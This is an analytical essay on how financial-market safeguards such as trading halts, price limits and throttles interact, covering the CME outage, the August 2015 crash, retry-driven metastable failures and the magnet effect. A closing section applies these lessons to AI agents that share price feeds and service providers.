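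A more recent failure affected the same futures exchange and currency pair as the 2016 crash. On 28 November 2025, an overheated data centre near Chicago halted CME's futures for about 11 hours, along with EBS, a currency platform that CME owns. *How resilient are decentralised markets?* (Barthe, Frei and Maag, 2026), a Swiss National Bank study, found that currency trading continued elsewhere but cost considerably more, mainly because futures prices were unavailable.

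The comparison between currencies is the best evidence for that explanation. EBS is the main platform for trading euros against dollars, so those traders lost both their platform and their futures price. John reported in *Currency trading costs jumped during November's CME outage, SNB report says* that the gap between bids and offers grew to three to eight times its normal size. Sterling trades mostly on a London Stock Exchange Group platform that kept working, but its gap against the dollar still widened by a factor of two to five. Currencies that trade on the same platform but have no CME futures were unaffected.

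Futures make up only about 2% of the volume in this part of the currency market, according to *CME outage sparks FX soul search* on Risk.net, yet some non-bank firms widened their quotes by as much as 124 times. At least one had to withdraw its prices altogether, Risk.net reported in *CME futures outage caused FX spot pricing problems*. A market can therefore be far more important as a source of prices than its share of trading would suggest.

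Lambert (2026), in *The Last Look…*, a column for the currency industry, thought the harm was overstated. He argued that the wider quotes came mainly from trading firms that deal in small amounts, that banks traded normally because they match many of their clients' orders internally, and that most customers went elsewhere. The Swiss study also found that trading never became impossible, and Lambert is right that a wider gap on a small order is weak evidence of the cost of a large one. But banks provided less support in 2016, when the crash came in the middle of the London night. The outage also took place without heavy selling, so it shows that dealers depend on futures prices for sterling, but not how much a ten-second loss of those prices matters during a crash.

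### Shares, funds and futures on 24 August 2015

On the morning of Monday 24 August 2015, safeguards interrupted trading in US futures, shares and funds within the same half hour. An SEC staff research note, summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, describes the sequence. Before the stock market opened, S&P 500 futures fell 5% from Friday's close, the most the exchange's price limit allowed, and futures trading paused from 9:25 until 9:30. During those last five minutes before the opening, no one could use futures prices to judge how much further the market might fall.

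Many shares then opened late. On volatile days, the New York Stock Exchange uses staff as well as software to find an opening price that balances buyers and sellers. By 9:35 it had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there, and by 9:45, 86%. Shares that had not yet opened there were already trading on other venues, but without the large opening auction that normally establishes a price.

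The main S&P 500 ETF opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35, but was back above its opening price by 9:40. Many other funds did much worse. Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price in line with its holdings, but arbitrageurs need to know what the shares the fund holds are worth and be able to trade both those shares and the fund.

A hypothetical fund owns one share in each of two companies. Both shares closed at $50 on Friday, so the fund was worth $100. On Monday the first share trades at $46 and the second has not opened. If the second is still worth $50, the fund is worth $96. If it has fallen as much as the first, the fund is worth $92, and if it has fallen 16%, the fund is worth $88. A careful market maker bids a little under $88. If that is the highest bid, the next person to sell the fund gets at least 4% less than the middle estimate of $92, although nobody knows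 of any problem with the fund.

The fall in a fund's price could then trigger a halt in the fund. There were 1,278 trading halts that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, the wider family that includes ETFs. The other 220 were in ordinary shares and other securities, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Once a fund had halted, arbitrageurs could no longer buy it to correct its price. Anyone who wanted to use the fund to judge or hedge the value of the shares also lost a reference price.

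Each safeguard blocked a different part of the correction. The late openings hid the value of the shares, the futures limit removed another guide to that value, and the halts prevented trading in the funds. But futures trading had resumed by 9:30, so the futures limit may have added to the confusion at the opening but could not have contributed directly to the halts that followed.

The halts were concentrated in less-traded funds. The consulting firm Cornerstone Research examined 462 ETFs for the SEC, which published the work with its *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017).

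| Average shares traded per day | ETFs in the group | ETFs that halted |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 million | 48 | 1 (2%) |
| 500,000 to 5 million | 127 | 23 (18%) |
| Fewer than 500,000 | 287 | 66 (23%) |

Of the 90 funds that halted, only 16 halted just once. Fifty halted more than four times, and one halted 11 times. Each halt lasted at least five minutes, so that fund went at least 55 minutes without trading.

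Trading in a fund can halt repeatedly because the band of allowed prices depends on recent trades. Suppose a fund worth $95 reopens at $80 because few buyers have arrived, and its new band is 10% either side of that price. The fund cannot trade above $88, so buyers who recognise a bargain can trigger another halt by pushing the price up towards $95. Each halt also makes it harder for market makers to plan, since they may buy the fund between halts and be unable to sell it a minute later. The exchanges later changed their reopening rules.

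The halts also disrupted the options market. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something at a set price, and trading in options on an ETF stops whenever the ETF halts. Cornerstone found that options on the halted funds also spent longer without firm quotes while trading was open. Market makers apparently did not return as soon as the rules allowed.

### A market-wide halt that did not happen

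The late openings also affected the market-wide halt, a safeguard that depends on the S&P 500 index. The company that calculates the index generally used prices only from the exchange where each share has its main listing. Until a share opened in New York, the index used its closing price from Friday.

The published index therefore fell only 5.2% that morning, short of the 7% threshold for a market-wide halt. The futures fell 7%, and shares in the main S&P 500 ETF, valued at their latest trade on any venue, fell 8%. An index built from live prices would probably have reached the threshold.

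It isn't clear that a market-wide halt would have helped. It might have given the New York exchange time to open its remaining shares, or it might have frightened more investors into selling. Either way, one safeguard had kept another from measuring the fall correctly. Interacting safeguards usually cause problems by making each other more likely to act, but here the delay in one market made a market-wide halt less likely.

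### Funds that fell while their holdings were trading

Missing share prices can't fully explain what happened to the funds. QQQ, a large ETF that follows the Nasdaq-100 index, was extremely volatile that morning even though every share listed on Nasdaq opened on time and market makers in QQQ could see current prices for its holdings.

Another rule may have interfered with arbitrage in QQQ. A trader who buys an underpriced fund usually sells its holdings short, which means selling borrowed shares. After a share's price falls sharply, US rules generally let short sellers trade only at prices above the best bid, so they have to wait for a buyer to accept a higher price. By the end of the day, this restriction had applied to 42 companies that together made up more than half the value of the Nasdaq-100. The SEC staff's summary does not list when each restriction began, so it is uncertain whether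 enough of them were in force to impede arbitrage when QQQ fell.

Selling pressure is a simpler explanation, because a market with so many sellers and so few buyers would have struggled even if every price had been available. In the minutes after the opening, trading volume in exchange-traded products was between about five and nine times normal, depending on their size, while the quantity on offer near the best prices was more than 90% lower than usual. Ordinary shares also suffered, with 21 of the 41 largest companies falling at least 10% at some point that day.

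Three ETFs that follow the S&P 500 provide a closer comparison, because the late openings affected their holdings in the same way. The largest fund, SPY, and a similar one from Vanguard both followed the futures price fairly closely, with bid-ask spreads about six times wider than usual. The third, IVV from iShares, strayed far from the futures price and halted twice. Between the two halts, its spread was more than 250 times wider than usual. The futures spread was only about 50% wider than usual at the time, so IVV's market makers had a good reference price available and either did not trust it or could not act on it.

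The halts may have worsened IVV's fall, but something else must have started it, since a fund halts only after its price has moved too far. A sudden burst of selling in IVV could have started the fall, and the first halt could then have made market makers reluctant to return. Cornerstone described its work as preliminary and did not try to separate these causes. Missing prices probably made many funds' falls worse that morning, but a fund could collapse without them, and about 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts that day.

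Surprisingly, whenever IVV was open for trading, the gaps between bids and offers on its options were similar to those on options on the other two funds. Cornerstone suggested that options dealers may use other funds or futures to price and hedge when one market is in trouble. A halt does less harm when firms have another price that moves with the missing one and are willing to use it.

### What an AI agent would lose

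AI agents also depend on services their owners do not control, such as a price feed, a supplier's stock list, a fraud score, or a second AI model that checks their work. The risks described here are inferred from financial markets. The nearest parallel to AI agents is the automated trading systems that widened or withdrew their quotes during the CME outage of 2025.

Suppose thousands of purchasing agents from different firms check the price of computer parts against the same comparison service. A few odd prices trip the service's safeguard, which suspends the price data. Each agent has a sensible rule that it may not buy without a recent price, so they all stop buying. Sellers' agents notice that orders have collapsed and cut their prices sharply to attract buyers. When the service returns, the new prices look even odder than the ones that caused the suspension and trip the safeguard again.

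The loop occurs only if the agents' reactions change what the paused service measures. If a service that checks postal addresses goes down, thousands of agents may have to wait, but the addresses stay the same and the agents can carry on when the service returns. The risk is greater for prices, stock levels and ratings of other traders, because these change in response to what agents do.

Like the bond dealers, an agent may also lose more than information. An agent that books a hotel room expecting to be able to cancel through a booking service relies on that service to limit its losses. If the service pauses, the agent may still know what rooms cost, but every new booking is riskier, and a second source of room prices would not reduce that risk.

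Extra sources of information may be less independent than they look, as with the three bond-price providers whose prices went stale together. Similarly, if two checking services rely on the same AI model, suspending that model would disable both. A firm could find such dependencies in advance by cutting off one source in a test environment and checking which others stop updating.

A paused service can also do harm if it keeps returning the last price it recorded before the pause. An agent may go on buying based on that outdated price, and a spending alarm that uses the same price may fail to go off. Similarly, the market-wide halt did not trigger when the S&P 500 index still contained Friday's prices. An agent can enforce a limit on the age of its data only if each response includes the time of the last real observation.

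## Pauses and throttles that push the load elsewhere

When a service pauses, demand for it usually remains. Some people and programs wait, some give up, and the rest move to services that are still open. This movement, called displacement, can cause one safeguard to trigger another, because the open services have their own throttles, halts and capacity limits.

When one service pauses, the extra load on each of the others depends on how many there are. If eleven equal services share the demand and one pauses, the other ten each receive 10% more. If only three share it, the other two each receive 50% more. Suppose every service pauses when its load is 30% above normal. The ten remaining services keep running, but in the group of three a second service soon pauses, leaving the last with three times its normal load.

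Economists long expected trading halts to push volatility onto other exchanges. Clapham, Gomber and Panz, in *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?*, trace the argument to a 1994 model by Subrahmanyam, in which a halt on the main exchange sends traders to a smaller one. The smaller exchange has less liquidity, so their orders move the price more, and the halt shifts volatility without reducing it. The same reasoning underlies the suspicion that the New York exchange's slow-trading points drove sellers to less liquid venues in 2010. Later studies suggest that it holds for only some halts.

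### Trading that moved when New York stopped

On 8 July 2015 a technical fault stopped all trading on the New York Stock Exchange for 3 hours and 38 minutes, while the other US exchanges stayed open. The SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016) shows that the trading moved elsewhere, with Nasdaq taking a large part. Investors traded $87.3 billion of New York-listed shares that day, within the year's usual range of $65 billion to $126 billion.

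Trading became more expensive, but not drastically. Between 11:24 and 11:43, which includes the stop at 11:32, the average gap between bids and offers on New York-listed shares grew by 47%, and the amount on offer at the best prices fell by 20%. For Nasdaq-listed shares, whose main exchange was still working, the changes were about 2% and 3%. The gap widened most for small companies. New York had been the only exchange with the best price for just 7% to 11% of a typical day, so traders could usually find an equally good price elsewhere.

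The other exchanges coped with this traffic on a day when nothing was wrong with the shares themselves. *When a halt is not a halt* (Chakrabarty, Corwin and Panayides, 2011) examines a harder case: shares that opened late in New York because buy and sell orders were badly out of balance. Trading on other venues during the delay helped establish the right price and improved conditions once New York opened. But that trading was extremely costly, and prices there were extremely volatile, much as Subrahmanyam's model predicts.

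### European halts that emptied the other venues

In Europe, traders mostly pulled back from the venues that stayed open during a halt instead of moving their trading there. Clapham and colleagues examined 2,337 interruptions in the 30 largest German shares between 2011 and 2015. When a share's price moves too far, Xetra, the main German exchange, stops continuous trading for about two minutes and collects orders for an auction. Three smaller venues, which together had about a third of the trading, stayed open, so they should have become busier if traders had simply wanted to keep trading.

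| On the three smaller venues | Before the halt | During the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Value traded per minute | €320,000 | €40,000 |
| Gap between best bid and best offer | 0.10% | 0.41% |
| Value of orders close to the current price | €290,000 | €50,000 |

Volatility on those venues fell by 36%. Xetra's share of trading rose from 66% to 79% during its own halts, because trading fell more elsewhere. Clapham and colleagues conclude that exchanges don't need to coordinate their halts as long as traders treat one venue as dominant, because the traders' own behaviour provides the coordination.

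The FCA's *Catching a falling knife* reports the same pattern in London. It covers 51 occasions between January 2014 and June 2015 when a falling price halted trading in a large or medium-sized company's shares on the London Stock Exchange. During the five-minute auctions that followed, most trading on rival venues stopped and volatility there was very low. Dark pools, which hide their orders, take their prices from the main exchange, so trading in them effectively stopped. Large investment banks, which sold the most before the halts, tended to wait for the auction.

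When the main market halts, traders lose a reference price and a place to hedge, which can keep trading from moving to smaller venues. Those venues then take on no extra load, but anyone who has to trade immediately gets very poor terms. Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020), in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, call this a "hidden" circuit breaker. In their EU-wide data, the gap between bids and offers on smaller venues grew from 0.4% to 1.1% while the main market was halted, and traders cancelled more than twice as many orders as they entered.

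These studies cover similar markets within a few years of one another, and the German and London samples overlap in time, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. They also leave out some of the worst moments. The FCA excluded halts caused by news about a company, including those where a share halted many times in a day, and Clapham and colleagues dropped 240 interruptions that came too close together. These exclusions matter because a seller who will wait through one two-minute halt may not wait through five in a row.

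The Brexit vote provides a rougher test. On 24 June 2016, the day after the referendum, EU venues halted 429 shares a total of 1,250 times, compared with a typical 70 or so halts a day the week before. Guillaumie and colleagues compared the ten minutes before and after each halt or run of halts. On other venues trading the same shares, volatility was lower afterwards and the gap between bids and offers was on average 0.19 percentage points narrower. On ordinary days, that gap was usually a little wider after a halt. The Brexit result is reassuring, but halts tend to come when turbulence peaks, so conditions might have improved anyway.

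Traders left New York in July 2015 but not Xetra or London. One likely reason is the length of the New York stop, because few traders will wait nearly four hours when they can trade the same shares elsewhere. The European exchanges also kept accepting orders for an auction, so traders could still use them. And the New York fault cast no doubt on the value of the shares, whereas a halt after a sudden fall does. These differences are more useful than the average result for predicting what AI agents would do. Agents are likely to move if the pause is long or has no stated end, if the paused service doesn't hold their place in a queue, and if the alternative works well without that service.

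### Halts in one share and trading in others

Displaced traders can also move to a different share. Someone who cannot sell their shares in one bank may sell another bank's shares instead, to limit the loss if the whole sector falls. Two studies of such spillovers reached opposite conclusions.

*The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers* (Brugler, Linton and colleagues, 2018) uses London data from July and August 2011 to compare 169 halts with 135 near-halts, in which a share came within one percentage point of its threshold but did not cross it in the next 15 minutes. Shares that were still trading had about 7% lower volatility after a halt than after a near-halt at a similar time and date, and slightly narrower gaps between bids and offers. One explanation is that a halt stops traders and their programs from reacting to the halted share's volatile price.

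Brugler and colleagues describe the fall in volatility as half a standard deviation, but they appear to have divided a change in the logarithm of volatility by the standard deviation of volatility itself. Using the standard deviation of the logarithm, the effect is closer to a seventh of a standard deviation. It is only just statistically significant, and they caution that it might not hold when the whole market is under stress.

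Cui and Gozluklu (2016), in *Intraday Rallies and Crashes*, found that trading halts in the United States harmed the market for related shares. They studied 54 halts in large companies' shares between 2010 and 2013 and identified the shares that arbitrageurs were most likely to trade alongside the halted one, such as those whose prices had followed a similar path. During the halts, trading volume and short-term volatility in these related shares each rose by about 14% of their normal level, compared with similar shares that had no such link.

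The halts may not have caused all of that. Volume in the related shares had already jumped by more than half just before trading stopped. The spillovers were also strongest on days with rumours or other news about the halted company, which could move its rivals' shares even without a halt. But Brugler and colleagues averaged over some 600 shares, which could easily have hidden a burst of trading in the two or three closest substitutes. Both results can be right if a halt calms most shares a little and disturbs a few. For AI services, that would mean looking for displaced demand at the closest substitutes, because an industry-wide figure could hide it.

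### Overloads that outlast their cause

When a market halts, a human trader can decide to wait. Software responds as its designers chose in advance, often by sending the same request again (a retry) or by switching automatically to another provider when the first one stops or refuses (a fallback). It is therefore more likely than a human trader to send demand elsewhere, and to do so within milliseconds.

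Both habits are sensible most of the time, because many failures last a fraction of a second and a second attempt succeeds. But Brooker (2021), who writes about the design of large computer systems, warned that this everyday success is misleading. A team that adds retries will see its daily error rate drop and conclude that the system has improved, even though the same retries can turn a small outage into a long one.

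*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) sets out a framework for metastable failures, which are overloads that continue after their original cause has gone. They begin when a trigger, such as a burst of traffic or a broken machine, hits a system already running fairly close to its limit. The system's reaction then creates extra work, which keeps it overloaded.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) explains why operators run systems close to the limit. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests per second. Adding a cache (a store of recent answers) that handles 90% of requests lets the system serve 3,000 per second with the same database. This saves the operator from paying for more database capacity, but if the cache fails at full load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

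In an example from Huang and colleagues, a service that can handle 1,000 requests per second receives 700. Interference from other work cuts its capacity to 600. Requests start to fail, the customers' software retries them, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the interference ends and capacity returns to 1,000, the load stays at 1,400 because requests are still failing and being retried.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to parts of a system that are each stabilising alone but destabilise one another when combined. The paper simulates a server that can process 35 requests in each time step and normally receives 30. Customers' software resends any request that goes unanswered for four steps. The server recovers after a short surge, but never after a longer one. Its queue fills with retries, and it spends its time answering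 requests it has already answered, while new requests wait long enough to trigger more retries. A test of either part alone would find no fault, because the server works steadily through its queue and the customers' software makes sure no requests are lost.

Outages of this kind are fairly rare but severe. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports, mostly written by the companies that had the outages, and identified 21 that were probably metastable. These included at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud company, over a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the 21. The longest, at IBM in June 2021, lasted over three days. The count depends on judgement, because some reports gave few details.

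In the AWS outage of 7 December 2021, adding capacity to a service exposed a hidden bug and caused a surge of traffic. Retries then kept the system overloaded, and the disruption lasted more than nine hours, affecting airlines and payment systems. In an earlier AWS outage, in September 2015, overloaded servers were taken out of service one after another, which increased the load on the rest. The same pattern occurs when trading firms reach their limits in turn, but here a single company owned all the servers and still could not stop it quickly.

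In more than 55% of the cases, engineers recovered by shedding load, which means deliberately refusing or dropping requests. Throttles therefore often help systems recover, but they can also move an overload elsewhere, depending on what the refused customers do next.

*Analyzing metastable failures*, by employees of a very large cloud company, says that the usual protective mechanisms prevent or limit the vast majority of failures, so removing retries altogether would be a mistake. It adds that in the worst cases the failure spreads to other services that depend on one another.

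### Three providers and one pause

Suppose three companies provide the same AI service, and each receives 80 requests per second but can serve 100. If one pauses, its customers' software switches to the other two, which then receive 120 each. Together they can serve only 200 of the 240 requests per second, so retrying or rerouting cannot prevent 40 requests per second, or one in six, from going unserved.

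Now suppose the software retries each refused request up to three times, and every attempt has the same chance *p* of refusal. A customer fails only if all four attempts fail, which has probability *p*⁴. Each provider still serves 100 customers out of 120, so:

1 − *p*⁴ = 100/120

This gives *p* ≈ 0.64. The average customer makes 1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ ≈ 2.3 attempts, so each provider receives about 277 requests per second instead of 120. The extra traffic does not help the customers as a group, because one in six still goes unserved.

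But no single customer has a reason to stop retrying. A customer who tries only once while everyone else retries has a 36% chance of success, compared with 83% for the others.

So far, refusing a request has cost the providers nothing. In reality a provider must at least receive the request, check who sent it and reply. If each refusal takes a fraction *c* of the work of serving a request, then the number served plus *c* times the number refused cannot exceed 100 per second. The results change quickly as *c* grows:

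| Work needed to refuse a request, compared with serving it | Served per second by each provider, no retries | Requests received per second, with retries | Served per second by each provider, with retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 277 | 100 |
| One tenth | 98 | 352 | 72 |
| One fifth | 95 | 468 | 8 |
| One quarter | 93 | 480 | 0 |

When refusing a request uses capacity, retries turn refusals from a minor nuisance into a severe problem, because each refusal leaves less capacity for other requests, which causes more refusals and more retries. In the last row, turning customers away would by itself take more than the providers' entire capacity.

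In all four rows, service returns to normal once the third provider reopens, but it would not if refusing a request took a third as much work as serving one. With every customer trying four times and failing, each of the three providers would receive 320 requests per second. Refusing them all would take as much work as serving 107, which is more than a provider's capacity of 100. The result would be a metastable failure, with nobody served even though all three providers are open and the original demand is only 80% of their capacity.

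The tipping point is a refusal rate of one half. Each provider then receives 150 requests per second, serves 75 and refuses 75. Refusing 75 takes as much capacity as serving 25, so the provider is working at its limit of 100. If the refusal rate falls below one half, the providers have spare capacity and recover. If it rises above one half, they return to refusing everyone. The same three companies with the same customers can therefore be healthy or stuck, depending on what happened an hour earlier.

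The example assumes harsher conditions than most real systems face. Providers deal with refusals before they serve anyone, customers retry immediately, and nobody gives up early or goes to a fourth provider. The example also assumes that refusing a request takes one fifth as much work as serving it, which would be unusual for a well-designed throttle. But some systems do a lot of work when requests fail. Huang and colleagues list a 2013 outage at Spotify in which retries and excessive logging of the failures sustained the overload for more than eight hours.

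Several changes would help. With at most two retries instead of three, the providers in the one-third case always recover once the third reopens. This depends on the numbers, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues note that limiting retries does not remove metastable failure in general. In their simulation, the failure disappeared when the software waited longer after each unsuccessful attempt (exponential backoff). It also disappeared when the server handled new requests before retries, which avoided the extra waiting.

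Spacing retries out works well for short pauses. If the third provider is unavailable for ten seconds and refusing a request takes little capacity, about 400 requests go unserved. Retries spread over the following minute add about seven requests per second to a system with room for 60 more. If the provider is unavailable for an hour, 144,000 requests go unserved, and waiting a minute between attempts only postpones most of the refusals.

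The remedy for a long pause is for customers' own software to hold back some requests. If it holds back 40 of the 240 requests per second, the two open providers each receive the 100 they can handle. The same number of customers go without service as in the first row of the table, but if refusing a request takes a fifth of the work of serving it, the two providers together now serve 200 customers per second instead of 16.

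### Agents that switch providers

How much of this applies to AI agents depends largely on how a provider turns them away. A rate limit can refuse a request before the AI model has done any work on it, so a refusal should take far less computation than an answer. The first row of the table is then a reasonable guide, and a flood of retries would be mostly harmless. A slow answer is more dangerous than a quick refusal. If an agent waits 30 seconds, gives up and asks again, the provider has to start over, even though it may already have done most of the work on the first answer.

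Agents also work in chains of steps, which adds a kind of retry that the example leaves out. If the eighth of ten requests in a task fails, an agent that restarts the task repeats seven requests that had already succeeded. If it switches to another provider, it may also have to send the whole history of the task, which would make the displaced request larger than the one the first provider refused. A provider that plans for 50% more requests after a rival's pause could therefore have too little capacity.

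A provider that receives the diverted load may also mistake it for an attack. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an article on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes a fictional scenario in which a minor bug takes down a major internet provider in July 2028. Companies' AI agents start up servers at other cloud firms. AI agents at those firms suspect a cyberattack, so they lock out new customers and throttle existing ones. Some companies switch to servers on their own premises, which increases demand for electricity, and the power utilities' agents respond with rolling blackouts.

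The cyberattack step is the most believable part of the story. A safeguard that only counts requests can't distinguish an attack from a sudden wave of unfamiliar agents leaving a failed rival. Locking out newcomers also protects existing customers, and engineers usually recovered from the computing outages by shedding load. Here, shedding load spreads the damage because the rejected agents can take their requests elsewhere.

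The blackouts are less plausible, because moving a computing job from one building to another doesn't by itself create much new demand for power. It could still overload a local network if enough companies in one area moved jobs at once. Such a chain continues only if the displaced load is large compared with the spare capacity at the next place, and a cloud firm or a utility could estimate this in advance.

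## Safeguards that bring on the condition they guard against

Some safeguards make the danger they guard against more likely. Traders who expect a halt at a 7% fall may sell before trading stops, and their selling helps to cause that fall. A rule that sells a firm's losing positions limits that firm's losses, but the sales also lower the price, which can trigger similar rules at other firms. Either process can turn a modest fall into a large one. The first depends on traders expecting that a halt may be coming, while the second can happen even if nobody expects the forced sales.

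### Selling before a halt

The magnet effect is the tendency of a price near a halt threshold to move towards it because traders act before the halt. Suppose an investor has to raise cash today and the market is one percentage point from a halt. Selling now is safer than waiting for a better price, because a halt could make selling impossible. If enough investors sell for this reason, their selling triggers the halt.

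Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that a safeguard can bring on the condition it guards against even if everyone sees the same news and no trader is big enough to move the price alone. An early draft with the same title, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), explains the mechanism in detail. In the model, two groups of investors trade shares and can lend to each other. The group that is more optimistic about company profits borrows from the other to buy extra shares. The optimists can manage this debt while the market is open, because they can sell some shares whenever the price falls. The price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth.

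If the price falls to the threshold, the market closes for the rest of the day. The optimists then cannot sell, and bad enough news would leave them unable to repay their debts. They therefore have to clear those debts before the market closes, and only the pessimists can buy their shares. The pessimists will not pay more than they think the shares are worth, so their valuation alone determines the price at the threshold, even if they own only a small part of the wealth. The optimists know this, so they start selling before the price reaches the threshold and sell more as the price approaches it.

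For example, the optimists value a share at $100, the pessimists value it at $96, and the optimists have three quarters of the wealth. The price starts at $99, and a 5% fall, to about $94, closes the market. Without the halt, the price would reach $94 only after news that lowered both valuations by 5%. With the halt, the pessimists alone set the price at that point, and news that takes about 2% off their $96 is enough. The price falls 5% on news that justifies a fall of 2%. (The full model is more complicated, because the possibility of a halt also lowers the starting price.)

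Volatility rises near the threshold for the same reason. Bad news makes the shares less valuable and also makes a halt more likely, which gives the optimists a further reason to sell. The effect is stronger when the pessimists have less money, because they then have little influence on the price in normal trading, and the price changes more when their opinion alone determines it. If they had half the wealth in the example, the price would start at $98, and bad news of about 3% would close the market.

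In the model, a tight threshold makes very large daily price swings rarer but medium-sized ones more common. A regulator who sets the threshold based on years without a halt will underestimate how often the market reaches it.

To test the model, the researchers used trading records for S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and calculated how far the market was from the next halt at each moment. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that as the market neared a halt, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading volume grew, and sharp falls became more likely relative to sharp rises. This method doesn't depend on actual halts, which are rare. But a market close to the threshold has already fallen a long way, and prices tend to swing more after a big fall even in markets without halts. The results fit the model, but they are weaker evidence of how much volatility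 the halt itself adds.

A halt that raises volatility can still do more good than harm. The 2017 draft concluded that halts make investors worse off by preventing them from sharing risk, but the published version found that halts could leave investors better or worse off. Closing the market hurts investors if they trade mainly to pass risk to those more willing to bear it, but it can save them from bad bets if they trade mainly on irrational beliefs.

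During a crash, it is hard to tell which motive matters more. In March 2020 the US market-wide halt took effect four times in ten days. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as it approached the threshold, and thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

### China's four days with a market-wide halt

China's main share index, the CSI 300, fell 45% between June and August 2015. The regulator responded with a market-wide halt, which came into force on 1 January 2016. If the index moved 5% from the previous day's close, all trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it moved 7%, trading stopped for the rest of the day. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, give the times at which the market reached each threshold:

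| | 4 January 2016 | 7 January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading stops | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes after 15 minutes | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes for the day | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

On 7 January people could trade for only about 13 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day. In the four trading days it was in force, the market lost more than 10% of its value.

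The second threshold probably caused much of the harm. When trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of only about two percentage points would close the market for the day, so anyone who needed to sell had good reason to do it immediately. Something similar happened in the US on 27 October 1997, the first time its market-wide halt took effect. A fall of about 4.5% stopped trading for 30 minutes. Prices reached the next threshold 24 minutes after the market reopened, and trading ended early.

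Prices might have fallen as quickly without the halts. To check, Jian and colleagues used second-by-second data on index futures to compare the days when the rule was in force with a period without it, in which the index also moved far enough to have triggered a halt. With the rule in force, sudden price jumps, especially downward ones, became more likely as the index neared the threshold, while the chance of a further fall and ordinary volatility changed little. In the period without the rule, closeness to the same threshold had no significant effect on jumps.

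Demand for immediate trades rose before the halts, while the supply of waiting orders did not change significantly. This suggests that people hurried to trade, as the magnet effect predicts, rather than that buyers withdrew.

The comparison is unusually useful because it shows nearly the same market with and without the safeguard. But the evidence for the halts' effect comes from only two days of crashes. Jian and colleagues also argue that no major economic news arrived while the rule was in force, but it is hard to be sure of this because the market lost a tenth of its value that week.

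Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, also concluded that the halts failed to stabilise the market. They found that the halts made prices take longer to adjust to news and contributed to volatility and speculation. They stress that individual investors dominate Chinese trading, so a market where professional firms do most of the trading might react differently.

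### A market-wide halt and a price limit together

Chinese shares also had daily price limits, which prevented a typical share from trading more than 10% above or below its previous close. Wong, Kong and Li (2020), in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, studied how the two safeguards affected each other. They looked at a small group of shares that reached their upper limits while the rest of the market was collapsing.

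The price of these shares accelerated towards the upper limit, and did so more strongly when a market-wide halt was more likely. On one of the study's measures of closeness to a halt, this effect was six times as strong when the index came within three percentage points of the halt threshold.

This is the most direct evidence that traders' expectation of one safeguard can push a price towards another. A person who wants to buy a rising share loses the chance if the share reaches its limit or if the whole market halts. Waiting is riskier when both the limit and the halt are close than when only one is.

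This interaction between the two safeguards would not have deepened the crash, though. The shares were rising in a falling market, so the rush to buy them would, if anything, have moved the index away from the threshold for a market-wide halt. A similar pull towards the lower limits would have been more harmful, because falling shares move the index towards a halt, but the sixfold figure applies only to upper limits.

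Traders may rush because they want to exploit the price limit, and not only because they fear missing a trade. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* describes research on a strategy in which speculators push a share up to its limit and sell it the next day. They would also have to hurry if the whole market might close early.

Other evidence from Shanghai suggests that upper and lower limits work differently. In *Can price limits help when the price is falling?*, Wong, Liu and Zeng found that prices moved faster as they neared a limit. But near the lower limits, trading volume was below normal and the gap between bids and offers was wider, which looks more like a shortage of buyers than a rush of sellers.

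### Why European halts show no such pull

Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, found the opposite pattern in 3,271 interruptions on two major European venues. As prices neared the threshold, trading became less aggressive, less frequent and less volatile. Falling prices even started to reverse.

The results were the same whether the venue published its thresholds or kept them secret. Traders can't rush to beat a threshold they don't know about, so if anticipation were important in these markets, the published thresholds should have had a stronger pull than the secret ones.

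The most likely reason for the difference from China is that a European interruption restricts traders much less. It typically lasts a few minutes, ends with an auction and affects only one share, so traders can limit their risk by trading others in the meantime. They therefore have little reason to accept a bad price to avoid the wait. China's second threshold closed the entire market for the day. The halt in Chen and colleagues' model is similarly severe, and the whole effect depends on investors' fear of being unable to sell.

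The choice of measurements may also explain part of the difference. Jian and colleagues found no rise in ordinary volatility before the Chinese halts, only a greater chance of sudden jumps. Clapham tested aggressiveness, activity and volatility, but not jumps, so a study of jumps in Europe might still find a weak pull towards a halt.

*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) found that studies of the effect had mixed results. The studies covered different kinds of halts under different exchange rules, and many early ones used daily prices, which cannot show what traders do in the minutes before a halt. Market-wide halts are also so rare that most research covers single shares or futures.

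*The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined nine market-wide halts in six countries during the crash of March 2020. Prices accelerated before the halts, as expected from the magnet effect, but trading volume fell in most cases, whereas Chen and colleagues' model predicts a rise. Buyers holding back could produce the same acceleration without any rush to sell.

The magnet effect seems plausible for long market-wide halts with well-known thresholds, and weak or absent for short interruptions in single shares. It probably depends more on what traders lose during a halt than on whether a threshold exists.

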